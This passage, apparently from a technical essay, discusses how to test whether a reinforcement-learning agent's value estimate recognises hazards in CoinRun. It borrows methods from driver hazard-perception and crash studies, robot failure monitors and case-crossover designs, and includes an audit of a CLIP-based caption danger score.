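A strict definition creates the opposite problem, because people who have driven for decades are also decades older. Wu and colleagues compared novice and experienced drivers using an effect size that runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with the grouping. It was 0.453 for experience alone and 0.092 after they adjusted for age, sex and education. The adjustment is imprecise because their novices were 19 to 27 years old and their experienced drivers 25 to 45, which left few people of the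 same age to compare. Even so, the drop shows that a researcher can safely attribute only a small part of a large group difference to experience.

Age doesn't fully explain the difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers either. Ventsislavova and Crundall compared two such groups, drawn from students and staff, whose average ages were only two years apart, and the experienced drivers still predicted more hazards correctly.

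### Choosing weaker and stronger agents

A tester can measure an agent's skill directly by counting its deaths, whereas years of driving are only a rough guide to a person's skill. The tester can get agents of different skill in at least three ways.

The easiest option is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. The early copy plays badly and the late one plays well, and both have the same design and were trained on the same levels. However, an early critic has barely learned to predict reward at all, and its value may not fall at buzzsaws for that reason alone. Almost any sensible test would therefore separate it from the finished agent.

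Another way is to vary the number of training levels, as researchers have done in CoinRun. They trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from unseen ones. They also searched the networks for interpretable features, meaning patterns of activity that respond consistently to a recognisable object, such as a coin or a buzzsaw, and affect the value in a way that makes sense. Two people judged eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table averages over the two agents at each size and, for the features, over the two judges.

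| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, unseen levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

The completion figures are reliable, but the feature scores are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear.

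The smooth graphs matter most for hazard testing. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose steadily through the level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. These values may be excellent predictions on the training levels, because the agent nearly always finishes them and its value should rise steadily as the coin gets closer. A tester who used only those levels would find an almost perfect player with an accurate critic, and could easily credit it with recognising hazards, even though it fails more than a third of the time on unseen levels.

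An agent like this makes a better comparison than an early checkpoint if it has trained for as many steps as the strong agent. Its critic has finished learning, but probably learned something other than hazards. The experiment didn't measure how early the value fell at individual hazards, so it suggests which agents to compare but isn't itself a hazard test.

The most specific comparison uses an agent that never met one kind of hazard. The tester removes buzzsaws from the training levels, puts some other obstacle in their place so that the levels stay about as difficult, and trains a second agent normally. Lava then acts as a control, because both agents have met it. Suppose that the value falls in time for 80% of buzzsaws and 85% of lava pits in the normal agent, and for 15% and 83% in the other. The difference that belongs to buzzsaws is

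$$(80 - 15) - (85 - 83) = 63 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the second agent were simply worse at predicting reward, it would do badly on lava too. A drop in its value estimate at a buzzsaw is not clear evidence that it recognises the hazard, because the critic may be responding to an object it has never seen.

With any of these methods, the number of agents matters as well as the number of levels. Testing on ten thousand levels measures one agent's behaviour very precisely, but comparing one agent from each group is like comparing one novice with one expert. The two CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels completed 61.8% and 64.1% of unseen levels, although their separate training runs used the same settings. Test items also vary, and in the 2019 perception test, differences between clips accounted for 65% of the variation that the statistical model assigned to clips and drivers together.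 Ventsislavova and colleagues warn that ignoring the variation between items leads to too many false findings of group differences.

### How a stronger agent can look worse

If the driver comparison holds for agents, the stronger agent's value should fall earlier. But its value may also fall much less. Of the two agents described earlier, the stronger one's value fell by 0.005 and the weaker one's by 0.14. A fixed threshold can then make the weaker agent look better at recognising buzzsaws.

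A tester can explain any result of this comparison afterwards. If the stronger agent's value estimate falls earlier, the tester can say that the agent anticipates hazards like an expert. If the estimate hardly falls, the tester can say that the agent is confident, also like an expert. A comparison that counts as a success either way is no evidence that the agent recognises hazards. Driver researchers face a similar problem, as Ventsislavova and Crundall point out that expert drivers may click late, or not at all, because they think they can handle the situation. This is a complication in driver research, but if a critic has learned to predict the agent's own reward accurately, its estimate should hardly fall at hazards the agent can handle.

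Comparing training checkpoints by the size of the dip in value is even more misleading, because the dip should grow and then shrink. At the start of training the critic has learned nothing, so the value stays level. Later the critic has learned that buzzsaws are deadly but the agent still often hits them, so the dip is large. By the end the agent clears nearly all of them, and the dip is small again. If the average dips at three checkpoints were 0.01, 0.12 and 0.01, training would seem to improve recognition between the first and second checkpoints and destroy it between the second and third.

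### Making the comparison fair

Every critic should evaluate the same recorded episodes, and these should come from several agents so that no critic evaluates only its own agent's style of play.

Running all the critics on the same recording doesn't remove the effect of skill, because each critic still predicts what its own agent would do next. Suppose the character in the recording runs into a buzzsaw. Ten steps before the last chance to escape, the skilled agent could take over and jump, so its value should still be about 0.945, while the weak agent's should be about 0.81. Once escape is impossible, both should be near zero. A perfect critic for the skilled agent would therefore show its large fall at the end, and a rule that counts only large falls would give the better agent the shorter lead time. Recordings in which the character clears the blade avoid this final fall.

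The tester can then score timing and depth separately. One way to score timing is to count the steps from the first usable cue until the value has completed half of its fall. If the value normally varies by 0.02 from step to step, a fall of 0.005 won't show in one recording, but averaging 2,500 independent recordings, aligned at the cue, reduces that variation to 0.0004. The weak agent's value might fall by 0.14 and reach the halfway point after 12 steps, while the skilled agent's value falls by 0.005 and reaches it after 8. The skilled agent responds first by this measure, but a fixed threshold of 0.05 would record no response from it.

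The depth of each fall in value needs to be compared with how often that agent actually fails. If the agent whose value falls by 0.005 actually died at 5% of its buzzsaws, the fall should be nearly 0.05, and the critic would be missing most of the danger. The tester can also check the timing of the fall against the agent's own results, by restoring saved states and letting the agent play on from each one many times. If its real chance of finishing hardly changes until late in the window, a late fall in value doesn't mean the critic is slow. This check takes a lot of computing for a skilled agent, because with a failure rate of 0.5%, even 10,000 attempts from one state leave a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points.

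Finally, the tester should write down the expected direction of each difference before looking at any results. Helman and colleagues did this for their main test, predicting that experienced drivers would score higher. For agents, each measure needs its own prediction. If both agents recognise buzzsaws, the stronger one should show a shallower fall in value than the weaker one, no more false alarms, and at least as large a gap in value between jumping and running on. The timing of the fall should match the stronger agent's own chances of survival, so it may come later than the weaker agent's. A strong agent fails the test if its value stays level while its real chances of survival drop, even if it plays well.

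## Checking the score against later failures

A hazard perception test can separate novices from experts but still fail to predict which drivers will crash, so several research teams have compared drivers' scores with their crash records. Most found that drivers with worse scores crash more, but the effects are modest and every study has weaknesses.

### How well driver scores forecast crashes

Raftery and Wundersitz describe a large British study by Wells and colleagues (2008) that was already under way when Britain added the test to its licence exam, so the researchers could compare new drivers who had taken the test with those who hadn't. They counted crashes for which the driver accepted some blame, excluding those during low-speed manoeuvres such as parking. As Raftery and Wundersitz read the results, drivers who had passed the test reported 3% fewer of these crashes in their first year,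 after adjustment for age, sex, experience and how much they drove.

Among people who had passed the test, the crash rate was 4.5% lower for higher scorers than for the lowest scorers. The full difference may be larger, because this comparison leaves out people who failed. The crashes were also self-reported, and only about half of the people who received the first questionnaire returned it.

Boufous and colleagues (2011) used official records for 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales. Drivers who had failed the test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash in the following year as those who passed first time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.27 to 2.63. Raftery and Wundersitz consider this the best available estimate because it doesn't rely on drivers' own reports. The extra risk appeared only after two failures,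 and only among men. Repeated failure may also reflect something other than poor hazard perception, such as difficulty understanding the instructions.

Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) studied new drivers in Queensland in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* Those who scored below a pass mark on the test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year, not counting crashes while parked, parking or reversing. The confidence interval is 6% to 48%, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large.

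In *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV treats this 25% as the difference between people who failed the licensing test and people who passed it, and calls the test a good predictor. But the researchers in the study didn't use the official pass mark. They calculated the mark that best separated drivers who crashed from drivers who didn't, and a mark chosen this way usually works less well on new people.

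Horswill, Anstey and colleagues (2010), in *The crash involvement of older drivers is associated with their hazard perception latencies*, tested 271 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who took longer than 6.68 seconds on average to respond were 2.32 times as likely to have had a crash in the previous five years. The crashes came before the test, as in the Czech study, so the result isn't a forecast. A crash may change how someone drives or how readily they click.

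One large study found no link between scores and crashes. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, followed 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 for a year after they got their licences. Their test showed sequences of photographs from nine traffic scenes, and people clicked on the places where a hazard might appear. The result shows that a plausible test of hazard perception may fail to predict crashes. It doesn't directly contradict the Australian studies, because those timed people's responses to film.

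Some researchers use heavy braking as the outcome instead, because it is much more common than crashing. Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-based hazard perception test scores are associated with the frequency of heavy braking*, put dashcams in young drivers' own cars. Drivers who braked heavily more often per distance driven responded more slowly on the test. Raftery and Wundersitz report a similar result from Botzer and colleagues (2019), who tracked 33 students for six weeks with a phone app. Heavy braking can mean that a driver noticed a hazard late, but it is also the right response when a child runs into the road.

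### Why crashes are a noisy outcome

Most drivers have no crash for a score to predict. In *Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers* (Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), 125 of 147 young drivers (85%) reported no crashes since getting their provisional licences.

Suppose drivers with good scores average 0.16 crashes a year and drivers with poor scores average 0.20, which is 25% more. If crashes happen at random at these rates, about 85% of the good scorers and 82% of the poor scorers will have no crash that year. A researcher would need about 1,800 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the score would be of very little use for predicting what will happen to any one driver.

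Crash records also leave out the crashes that drivers avoided, which would be the best evidence of good hazard perception. They include crashes that had little to do with hazard perception, such as skids on a slippery road. A driver may also see a hazard in time but crash because they chose the wrong response, such as swerving into another car.

### What training studies add

If hazard perception prevents crashes, improving it should reduce them. Thomas and colleagues tested this by giving about half their drivers a short computer course. The trained drivers identified an average of 1.98 of the nine hazards before the course and 6.77 afterwards. Untrained drivers took only the first test, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

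Over the following year, trained and untrained drivers showed no overall difference in crashes. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men. Trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, so the result for men deserves some weight, but it still needs to be replicated.

*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) was a randomised trial that offered some British learners three online hazard perception modules. The 769 drivers in this group reported 0.041 collisions per thousand miles in their first year of driving alone. The control group reported 0.045, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

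Only 11% of the people offered the modules completed even one, so the study mainly tested the effect of offering them. Those who completed at least one needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which includes the hazard perception test, compared with 1.37 in the control group. Weekley and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who complete optional training may also prepare harder for the exam.

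Raftery and Wundersitz describe a randomised trial by Horswill and colleagues (2022) in which a six-week online training course reduced heavy braking and speeding. But the evidence that training raises test scores is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents crashes. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that training could help people pass a licensing test without making them safer.

This problem can be worse for a critic, because a tester can raise its score without changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose the tester collects thousands of pictures of buzzsaws and trains only the critic's output layer to give each one a low value. The value would then fall promptly at nearly every buzzsaw. But the actor takes no input from the critic, so the agent would choose the same actions as before and die just as often. The value would probably also become a worse forecast, because it would fall just as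 far at buzzsaws the agent was almost certain to clear.

Choosing the best of 50 saved critics by hazard score has a milder version of this effect, because part of the top critic's lead is probably luck. A tester who has tuned or selected a critic on a hazard test therefore needs new levels to check whether its value estimates predict failures.

### Running the check on an agent

For a CoinRun agent, the check might work like this:

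1. The tester freezes the policy and the critic, so that neither changes during the test.
2. They decide how to turn a value trace into a prediction. For example, they might use the lowest value in the first ten steps of the hazard window.
3. The agent plays levels it has never seen, and the tester records the value at every step.
4. For each buzzsaw, the tester notes whether the agent died there, then checks whether lower values came before more deaths.

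The tester must take the value from the same part of the window whether the agent lived or died. The last 20 steps of each episode are unsuitable because a fatal episode ends at a hazard and a successful one ends at the coin, so values from those steps would easily separate the two outcomes even if earlier values did not predict them. The reading must also stop before the last moment at which the agent could escape.

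Episode length can also reveal the outcome. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared ways of combining warning scores over time. Summing the scores over the whole run worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer than successful ones. They concluded that this method detected failures mainly by their length, so its warnings came late. In CoinRun, death cuts an episode short, so a summed score could mislead in the opposite direction.

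Chance also limits the forecast. Suppose every buzzsaw is equally dangerous to an agent, and the agent dies at 0.5% of them because its policy occasionally picks the wrong action at random. A perfect critic would give the same value before each buzzsaw, so its values couldn't show which encounters would be fatal. The values can help forecast deaths only if some encounters are more dangerous than others, perhaps because the agent arrives too fast, and the agent's picture shows the difference.

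The tester can estimate this limit with repeated play from saved states, as described earlier. If the true chance of death hardly varies between encounters, a poor forecast isn't caused by a flaw in the critic.

### Ranking is different from calibration

A forecast can put encounters in the right order of danger without giving the right probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fatal encounter had a lower value than a randomly chosen survived one, with ties counting as half:

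$$\text{AUC} = P(V_{\text{died}} < V_{\text{lived}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(V_{\text{died}} = V_{\text{lived}})$$

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual survival rates. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 90% chance of survival to 1,000 encounters, the agent should survive about 900 of them. Halving every value would make the forecast badly calibrated but leave the AUC unchanged, because the order would stay the same. If an agent survives 99.5% of encounters, a forecast that gives every encounter a 99.5% chance of survival is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUC is 0.5.

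Ranking is enough if the tester only wants to pick out the most dangerous encounters for review. Calibration matters when they interpret the size of a fall in value, as in the earlier comparison with the agent's death rate. The value in CoinRun is discounted, so the tester should check its calibration against the discounted reward the agent went on to collect.

### Differences within one agent and between agents

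The driver studies compare people to test whether slower responders crash more. They don't show whether a particular driver responded slowly just before crashing. A tester can study both questions in agents, but should keep the results separate.

Suppose a weak agent has a value of 0.80 before every buzzsaw and dies at 20% of them, while a strong agent always has a value of 0.99 and dies at 1%. Each agent's value is constant, so it can't predict which of that agent's encounters will be fatal, and the AUC is 0.5 for each. But if the tester pools 1,000 encounters from each agent, the AUC rises to 0.75, because the weak agent has the lower value and most of the deaths.

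The pooled result shows only that the critics reflect how good their agents are. The tester should calculate the AUC for each agent separately and then average the results to find out whether a fall in value warns of a particular accident. Testing whether agents with better hazard scores die less often requires many agents, just as the driver studies need many drivers.

### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

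Suppose a skilled agent plays 10,000 new levels with one buzzsaw in each, and the buzzsaw kills it in 50 of them. The tester sets an alarm to go off whenever the agent's value estimate falls below a threshold. The alarm goes off in 90% of the fatal encounters and 5% of those the agent survives.

It therefore gives 45 correct alarms. The agent survived 9,950 encounters, and 5% of those is about 498 false alarms. Of some 540 alarms in total, only 45 came before a death:

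$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083$$

About 11 in 12 alarms are false, even though these detection and false-alarm rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.98 under the normal-curve model described earlier. The alarm is still informative, because the chance of death is about 8% after an alarm, compared with 0.5% overall. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

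The same alarm would look much better on an agent that died in 1,500 of the 10,000 levels. It would give 1,350 correct alarms and 425 false ones, so 76% of its alarms would be correct, but only because the agent dies more often. A tester should therefore report the number of failures and the number of false alarms alongside the AUC. With only 50 failures, the detection rate is also uncertain. Catching 45 of them is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%.

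### What the value adds to simpler predictors

Even if a value estimate forecasts failure well, it may add no information beyond simpler measurements. In CoinRun, the agent's speed and time spent on the level might predict death just as accurately.

The study of older drivers shows how to check. It compared hazard perception with a test of the useful field of view, which measures how much someone can take in at a glance. Drivers who failed that test were 2.70 times as likely to have crashed, similar to the figure for drivers who responded slowly to hazards. Each score accounted for some of the variation in crashes that the other did not.

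The tester can fit one model that predicts an agent's death from the simple measures alone and another that also uses the value, then test both on levels that weren't used to fit them. If the AUC is 0.80 without the value and 0.81 with it, the value adds very little. If it rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the value contains useful information that the simple measures miss.

The choice of simple measures affects what the comparison means. The distance to the nearest blade, read directly from the game's memory, contains information about the buzzsaw, while speed and elapsed time don't. If adding the value to that distance doesn't improve the prediction of failures, this may be because the critic has recognised the buzzsaw and the two measures overlap. The value would then be redundant as an alarm, but the result wouldn't be evidence against recognition.

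### Robot failure monitors as rivals

Robotics researchers have built failure monitors that don't need a value estimate. Römer and colleagues designed theirs, FIPER, for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. It combines two warning signs:

- **Unfamiliar pictures.** FIPER uses a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to copy its outputs on pictures from successful runs. The second network copies poorly on unfamiliar pictures, so a large mismatch means that the robot is seeing something new.
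- **Uncertain actions.** The policy generates many possible action sequences for the same picture. FIPER measures how widely they scatter, using a form of entropy that allows for several distinct good options.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Across five tasks, FIPER detected about 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method.

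The results may slightly overstate how well the methods work, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and type of threshold by how well they performed on the same five tasks. Balanced accuracy also does not account for how rare failures are. At FIPER's rates, 10,000 runs with 50 failures would produce about 3,500 alarms, of which about 46 would be correct.

Another competing predictor of failure is the consistency of the robot's plans. The monitors in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) check for inconsistent behaviour and for a lack of progress on the task. If a robot plans to move left and a moment later plans to move right over the same period, it may be about to fail.

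*ReAP*, the monitor that scores both the present view and the view expected after the proposed actions, learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Liu and colleagues compared it with eight other monitors on two robot models, OpenVLA and π0, that turn camera images and instructions into actions. The table shows three of the monitors, including SAFE-MLP, a classifier that predicts failure from the robot model's internal activity. The alarm time is a fraction of the failed run's length, and a missed failure counts as 1.

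| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Alarm time, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Alarm time, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.518 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.869 | 0.378 |
| ReAP | 0.770 | 0.326 | 0.865 | 0.395 |

On OpenVLA, FIPER was more accurate than ReAP but gave its alarms much later. On π0, FIPER, ReAP and SAFE-MLP were about equally accurate, and SAFE-MLP was slightly faster than ReAP. The best method to compare a value estimate against may therefore depend on the policy and on how much accuracy the tester would give up for an earlier warning.

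Liu and colleagues had no labels for the moment when each failed run went wrong, so they trained ReAP on a risk that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. A frame halfway through a failed run gets a risk of about 0.5 even if the robot made its mistake much later. An early alarm from ReAP therefore isn't evidence that it found the moment when things went wrong.

None of the eight monitors compared with ReAP uses a critic's value estimate, so these results don't show whether one would improve the forecast. A tester could find out in CoinRun with little extra work, because the agent's own network provides the policy's entropy and a measure of how unfamiliar the picture is, and the game provides the elapsed time. If adding the value improves a forecast that already uses all three, the value contains information about danger that they don't.

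### Why predicting failure doesn't show recognition

FIPER predicts failures without any information about what a hazard is, since it learns only from successful runs. A value estimate could do the same. If the agent tends to die in unfamiliar scenery, and the critic gives unfamiliar scenery low values, those values will predict deaths at buzzsaws even if the critic doesn't respond to the blades. Adding a measure of novelty to the comparison helps, but testers can only include causes they have thought of.

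A critic that recognises hazards can also forecast failure badly. Suppose the value drops as soon as each buzzsaw comes into view, and the agent then jumps and lands safely. The drop is a correct response in a hazard test but a false alarm in the forecast, because no death followed. Many of the 498 false alarms in the worked example could be of this kind, and the forecast alone can't separate them from drops unrelated to the buzzsaw.

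## Ruling out other causes of a fall in value

A tester can use recorded episodes alone to check for several other causes of a fall in value before changing the scene or the network.

### What else can lower the value

Elapsed time is an easily overlooked cause. If an agent's value drifts down over time and its accidents tend to happen late, the value will be low before accidents even if the critic doesn't respond to hazards. In the CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels, the value seemed to follow the number of steps remaining. Models that estimate value from video have a similar weakness. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) reports that general-purpose models, given the frames of a video in order, output steadily rising values, often regardless of how well the task was going. The paper shuffles the frames to correct this. *RynnValue* (2026), a value model for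 robots, also shuffles them and samples them at irregular intervals.

The agent's own movement may also cause the fall. An agent that is about to crash has often drifted off its usual course already, so what it sees is unusual before any hazard comes into view. It may also be moving fast, which leaves less time to correct a mistake. Scenery can also lower the value estimate. If the level generator often puts lava after narrow ledges, the critic may learn to give narrow ledges a low value.

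A value estimate sometimes falls without any cause in the scene. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, uses a learned estimate of collision risk. This estimate can drift during long stretches without a collision, because it is then trained mainly on its own next prediction.

Some of these causes are real signs of danger. A car that has left its line is more likely to crash, so a good critic should lower its value estimate. But that fall would be a response to the car's position on the track, not to the barrier it later hits.

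### Placebo moments

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask whether something a person did triggered a sudden event. In a case-crossover study, a design Maclure introduced in 1991, they compare the period just before the event with another period in the same person's life. This comparison cancels out age, sex and anything else that stays fixed, even if nobody measured it. *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision* uses the design to study whether older drivers' medicines are linked to collisions.

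For an agent, the tester pairs each moment before a contact with a contact-free moment from the same episode, called a placebo moment. They first standardise the value within each episode, so that a change of 1 means one standard deviation of that episode's values. If contact i happens at step $t_i$ and its placebo moment is $p_i$, the average deviation k steps before contact is

$$\Delta(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[z_i(t_i - k) - z_i(p_i)\right]$$

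where z is the standardised value and n the number of contacts. A negative Δ means that the value was lower before contacts than at ordinary moments in the same episodes.

The placebo moment must be one when the accident could have happened. *A case-crossover study of alcohol consumption* applies this rule to road crashes by using only control periods when the person was driving. Only 40% of the injured drivers had been driving exactly 24 hours before the crash, so the researchers used each person's most recent drive between 6 and 18 hours before it, which kept 56.8% of the drivers in the analysis. A tester should likewise leave out moments when the agent is standing still at the start of a level.

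The timing of the placebo moments also matters. Braeye and Hens (2020) explain in *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* that control periods taken only from before the event give a biased answer if the exposure is rising or falling over time. Researchers therefore often take them from both sides of the event, or from all comparable days in the same month. This may not remove every trend, and in their simulations Braeye and Hens sometimes had to model the season as well.

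This is a serious problem in CoinRun, because death ends the episode and placebo moments can only come from before it. With γ at 0.999, the value 100 steps earlier is about 10% lower because the coin is further away. Suppose the value would be 0.95 on clear ground, and a buzzsaw lowers it to 0.86. A placebo moment 100 steps earlier would also have a value of about 0.86, so the comparison would show no fall. The tester can avoid this by dividing out the expected discount, or by taking placebo moments at the same distance from the coin in episodes the agent survived. The second option no longer cancels differences between levels.

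### Matching on the hazard's position

Contact-free placebo moments may differ from pre-contact moments in many ways, including how close the nearest hazard is. To match the moments, the tester sorts them into groups with a similar distance to the hazard, bearing (the hazard's direction relative to the agent's heading) and time to contact (the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing). The tester then compares pre-contact and placebo moments only within the same group.

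If a critic responds correctly to the distance of a buzzsaw, matching on distance should remove most of the fall in value, because the control moments have a buzzsaw just as close. The disappearance of the fall after matching is therefore not evidence against recognition. If a fall remains, something other than the matched measurements must be causing at least part of it.

To look for the effect of the buzzsaw itself, the tester should compare moments that have a buzzsaw ahead with moments that don't. The two groups should match in everything else, including speed, elapsed time and stage of a jump.

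### Counting episodes instead of steps

Values at neighbouring steps are usually almost the same, so a thousand steps from one episode provide far less evidence than a thousand separate episodes. Neuroscientists have had this problem when looking for brain cells that represent the value of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of the task. A standard test classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, although chance should have produced slightly under 10%. The test also classified 42% of the simulated neurons that did represent an action's value as doing so.

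The test failed because it treated successive trials as independent. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* points out that neural activity and action values both change slowly, so they can easily drift together by chance. One of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's checks compared a neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions. A tester can similarly pair each value trace with the contact times from a different episode. If the value appears to fall as much before those times as before the episode's own contacts, the fall is unrelated to contact.

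To calculate a 95% confidence interval for Δ, the tester should resample whole episodes. They draw episodes at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, then recalculate Δ. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

All these controls require choices, such as how many steps before contact to examine and how wide to make the matching groups. The tester should make these choices, and decide what result would count as a pass, before looking at the data.

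### A warning signal that failed its own test

The caption-based danger score described earlier, which comes from a network called CLIP, shows why other causes need to be ruled out. In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported that the score rose several steps before a collision, and illustrated this with a single run of a simulated racing car.

In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming's *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested the claim on 360 episodes of the same racing task. They decided beforehand that the confidence weight, which the method calculates from the caption scores, would pass if its AUC for predicting contact within the next 20 or 40 steps was at least 0.60 and higher than that of the step number alone. None of the caption scores rose before contact. Across every version and every horizon from 1 to 40 steps, their AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, while those of the step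 number were between 0.512 and 0.614.

The September paper also reports different results on ordinary roads. The caption signals no longer had an advantage on medium roads, where the catastrophe rate was 28.0% with them and 26.0% without. The rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on hard roads but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on easy ones. The earlier explanation, that merging traffic on the medium roads gave the signal time to work, now has little support.

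On the racing task, lower collision costs largely reflected less movement. No agent completed even one of the route's seven stages in any of the 1,000 test episodes, and across six training methods the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.98.

### The October audit

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, audited what the caption score responds to. Their controls would work just as well on a value estimate, even though the score is not a critic. It was not trained on the agent's reward and does not predict anything about the agent's future.

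CLIP compares each picture with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. The margin is the picture's average match with the safe captions minus its average match with the danger captions. A formula turns the margin into the confidence weight, a number between 0 and 1. In the driver's-eye view, the margin is positive on 99% of steps, so the weight falls when the picture looks less safe.

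The main analysis used three driving policies that never received the score, so the score couldn't influence their actions. In 180 episodes, Tetteh and Fleming found 130 contacts that followed at least 20 contact-free steps. Starting about 20 steps before contact, the confidence weight was 0.160 lower than at placebo moments, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

After matching on five combinations of distance, bearing and time to contact, this fall was still between 0.131 and 0.153, and the matched groups kept at least 98% of the pre-contact moments. Tetteh and Fleming used groups because a straight-line adjustment would miss how the weight rose and then fell with distance. The weight averaged 0.716 when hazards were closest, about 0.79 at middle distances and 0.650 when they were farthest away.

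When Tetteh and Fleming divided the pre-contact moments by distance, the fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34 when it was near. If the score detected hazards, the fall should be larger when one was near, so this result does not establish that the score gives a 20-step warning. The fall was also larger when no hazard lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead, although only eight episodes contributed to that figure.

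They didn't test whether the near and far results differ. The 95% interval for near hazards runs from a fall of 1.07 to a rise of 0.33, so a substantial fall is possible there too. When they redrew the placebo moments 200 times, the interval excluded zero in only 10% of draws for near hazards and in 100% for far ones.

The fall also continued at a roughly constant rate until contact instead of getting steeper. For a critic, that would be weak evidence against recognition. *ReBound* (2026) compared a driving agent's critic with the returns it was trained to predict. The returns fell almost to zero just before a collision, but the critic's estimates were noticeably flatter.

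### What the captions were measuring

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the score measures how much the picture looks like a racing car on a track, which nearly all the captions describe. A car that has turned away from the track no longer fits that description, even if no barrier is near. They tested this by scoring the same pictures with different sets of captions. The table shows how many standard deviations the match with each set changed by before contact.

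| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Safe captions with their meaning negated | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Nonsense about a racing car, such as its being made of cheese | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |
| Original danger captions | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |

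Negating the safe captions made almost no difference. The match with the danger captions didn't rise before contact, and the two captions that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

A score that averaged the match with all eight captions, without contrasting safe and dangerous ones, reproduced 73% of the fall. The contrast still contributed something, because the original division of the captions produced the third-largest fall of the 70 possible divisions into two groups of four.

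Before running this control in full, Tetteh and Fleming tried it twice with too little data and got misleading results in opposite directions. They first tried three random divisions, found almost no fall, and concluded that the meaning of the captions was responsible. They then tried all 70 divisions on three policies. The original ranked eighth, which suggested that the meaning hardly mattered. In the full run, on nine policies, the original ranked third.

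### The same danger from another camera

The audit also rendered the same racing episodes from four cameras, which changed only the picture and not the car's movements or contacts. Across ten policies, the confidence weight fell by 0.45 standard deviations in the driver's-eye view. In the view from behind the car and the two overhead views, it fell by 0.14 or less, too little to distinguish from zero.

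Tetteh and Fleming predicted that the driver's-eye view would also work best in two other simulated tasks, but it didn't. In one, the score fell in three of the four views. In the other, where the hazards are flat discs on the floor, it fell only in the overhead views. They suspected that the discs were hard to see from the ground, so they made them taller without affecting the robot's movements. Contrary to their expectation, this didn't shift the advantage towards the ground-level view.

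A critic works only with the kind of picture it was trained on, so to repeat this control on critics, a tester would have to train a separate agent for each camera. The result still shows that a finding from one view may not apply to another.

The audit has other limits. The fall in value in the driver's-eye view shrank from 0.80 with three policies to 0.45 with ten, and the comparison of near and far hazards used only those three. The caption tests used one version of CLIP, and with a larger version the match with the danger captions did rise before contact, in all 200 draws of placebo moments. Nobody has yet tested whether the larger version responds to the hazards themselves.

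### Replacing the signal with a constant

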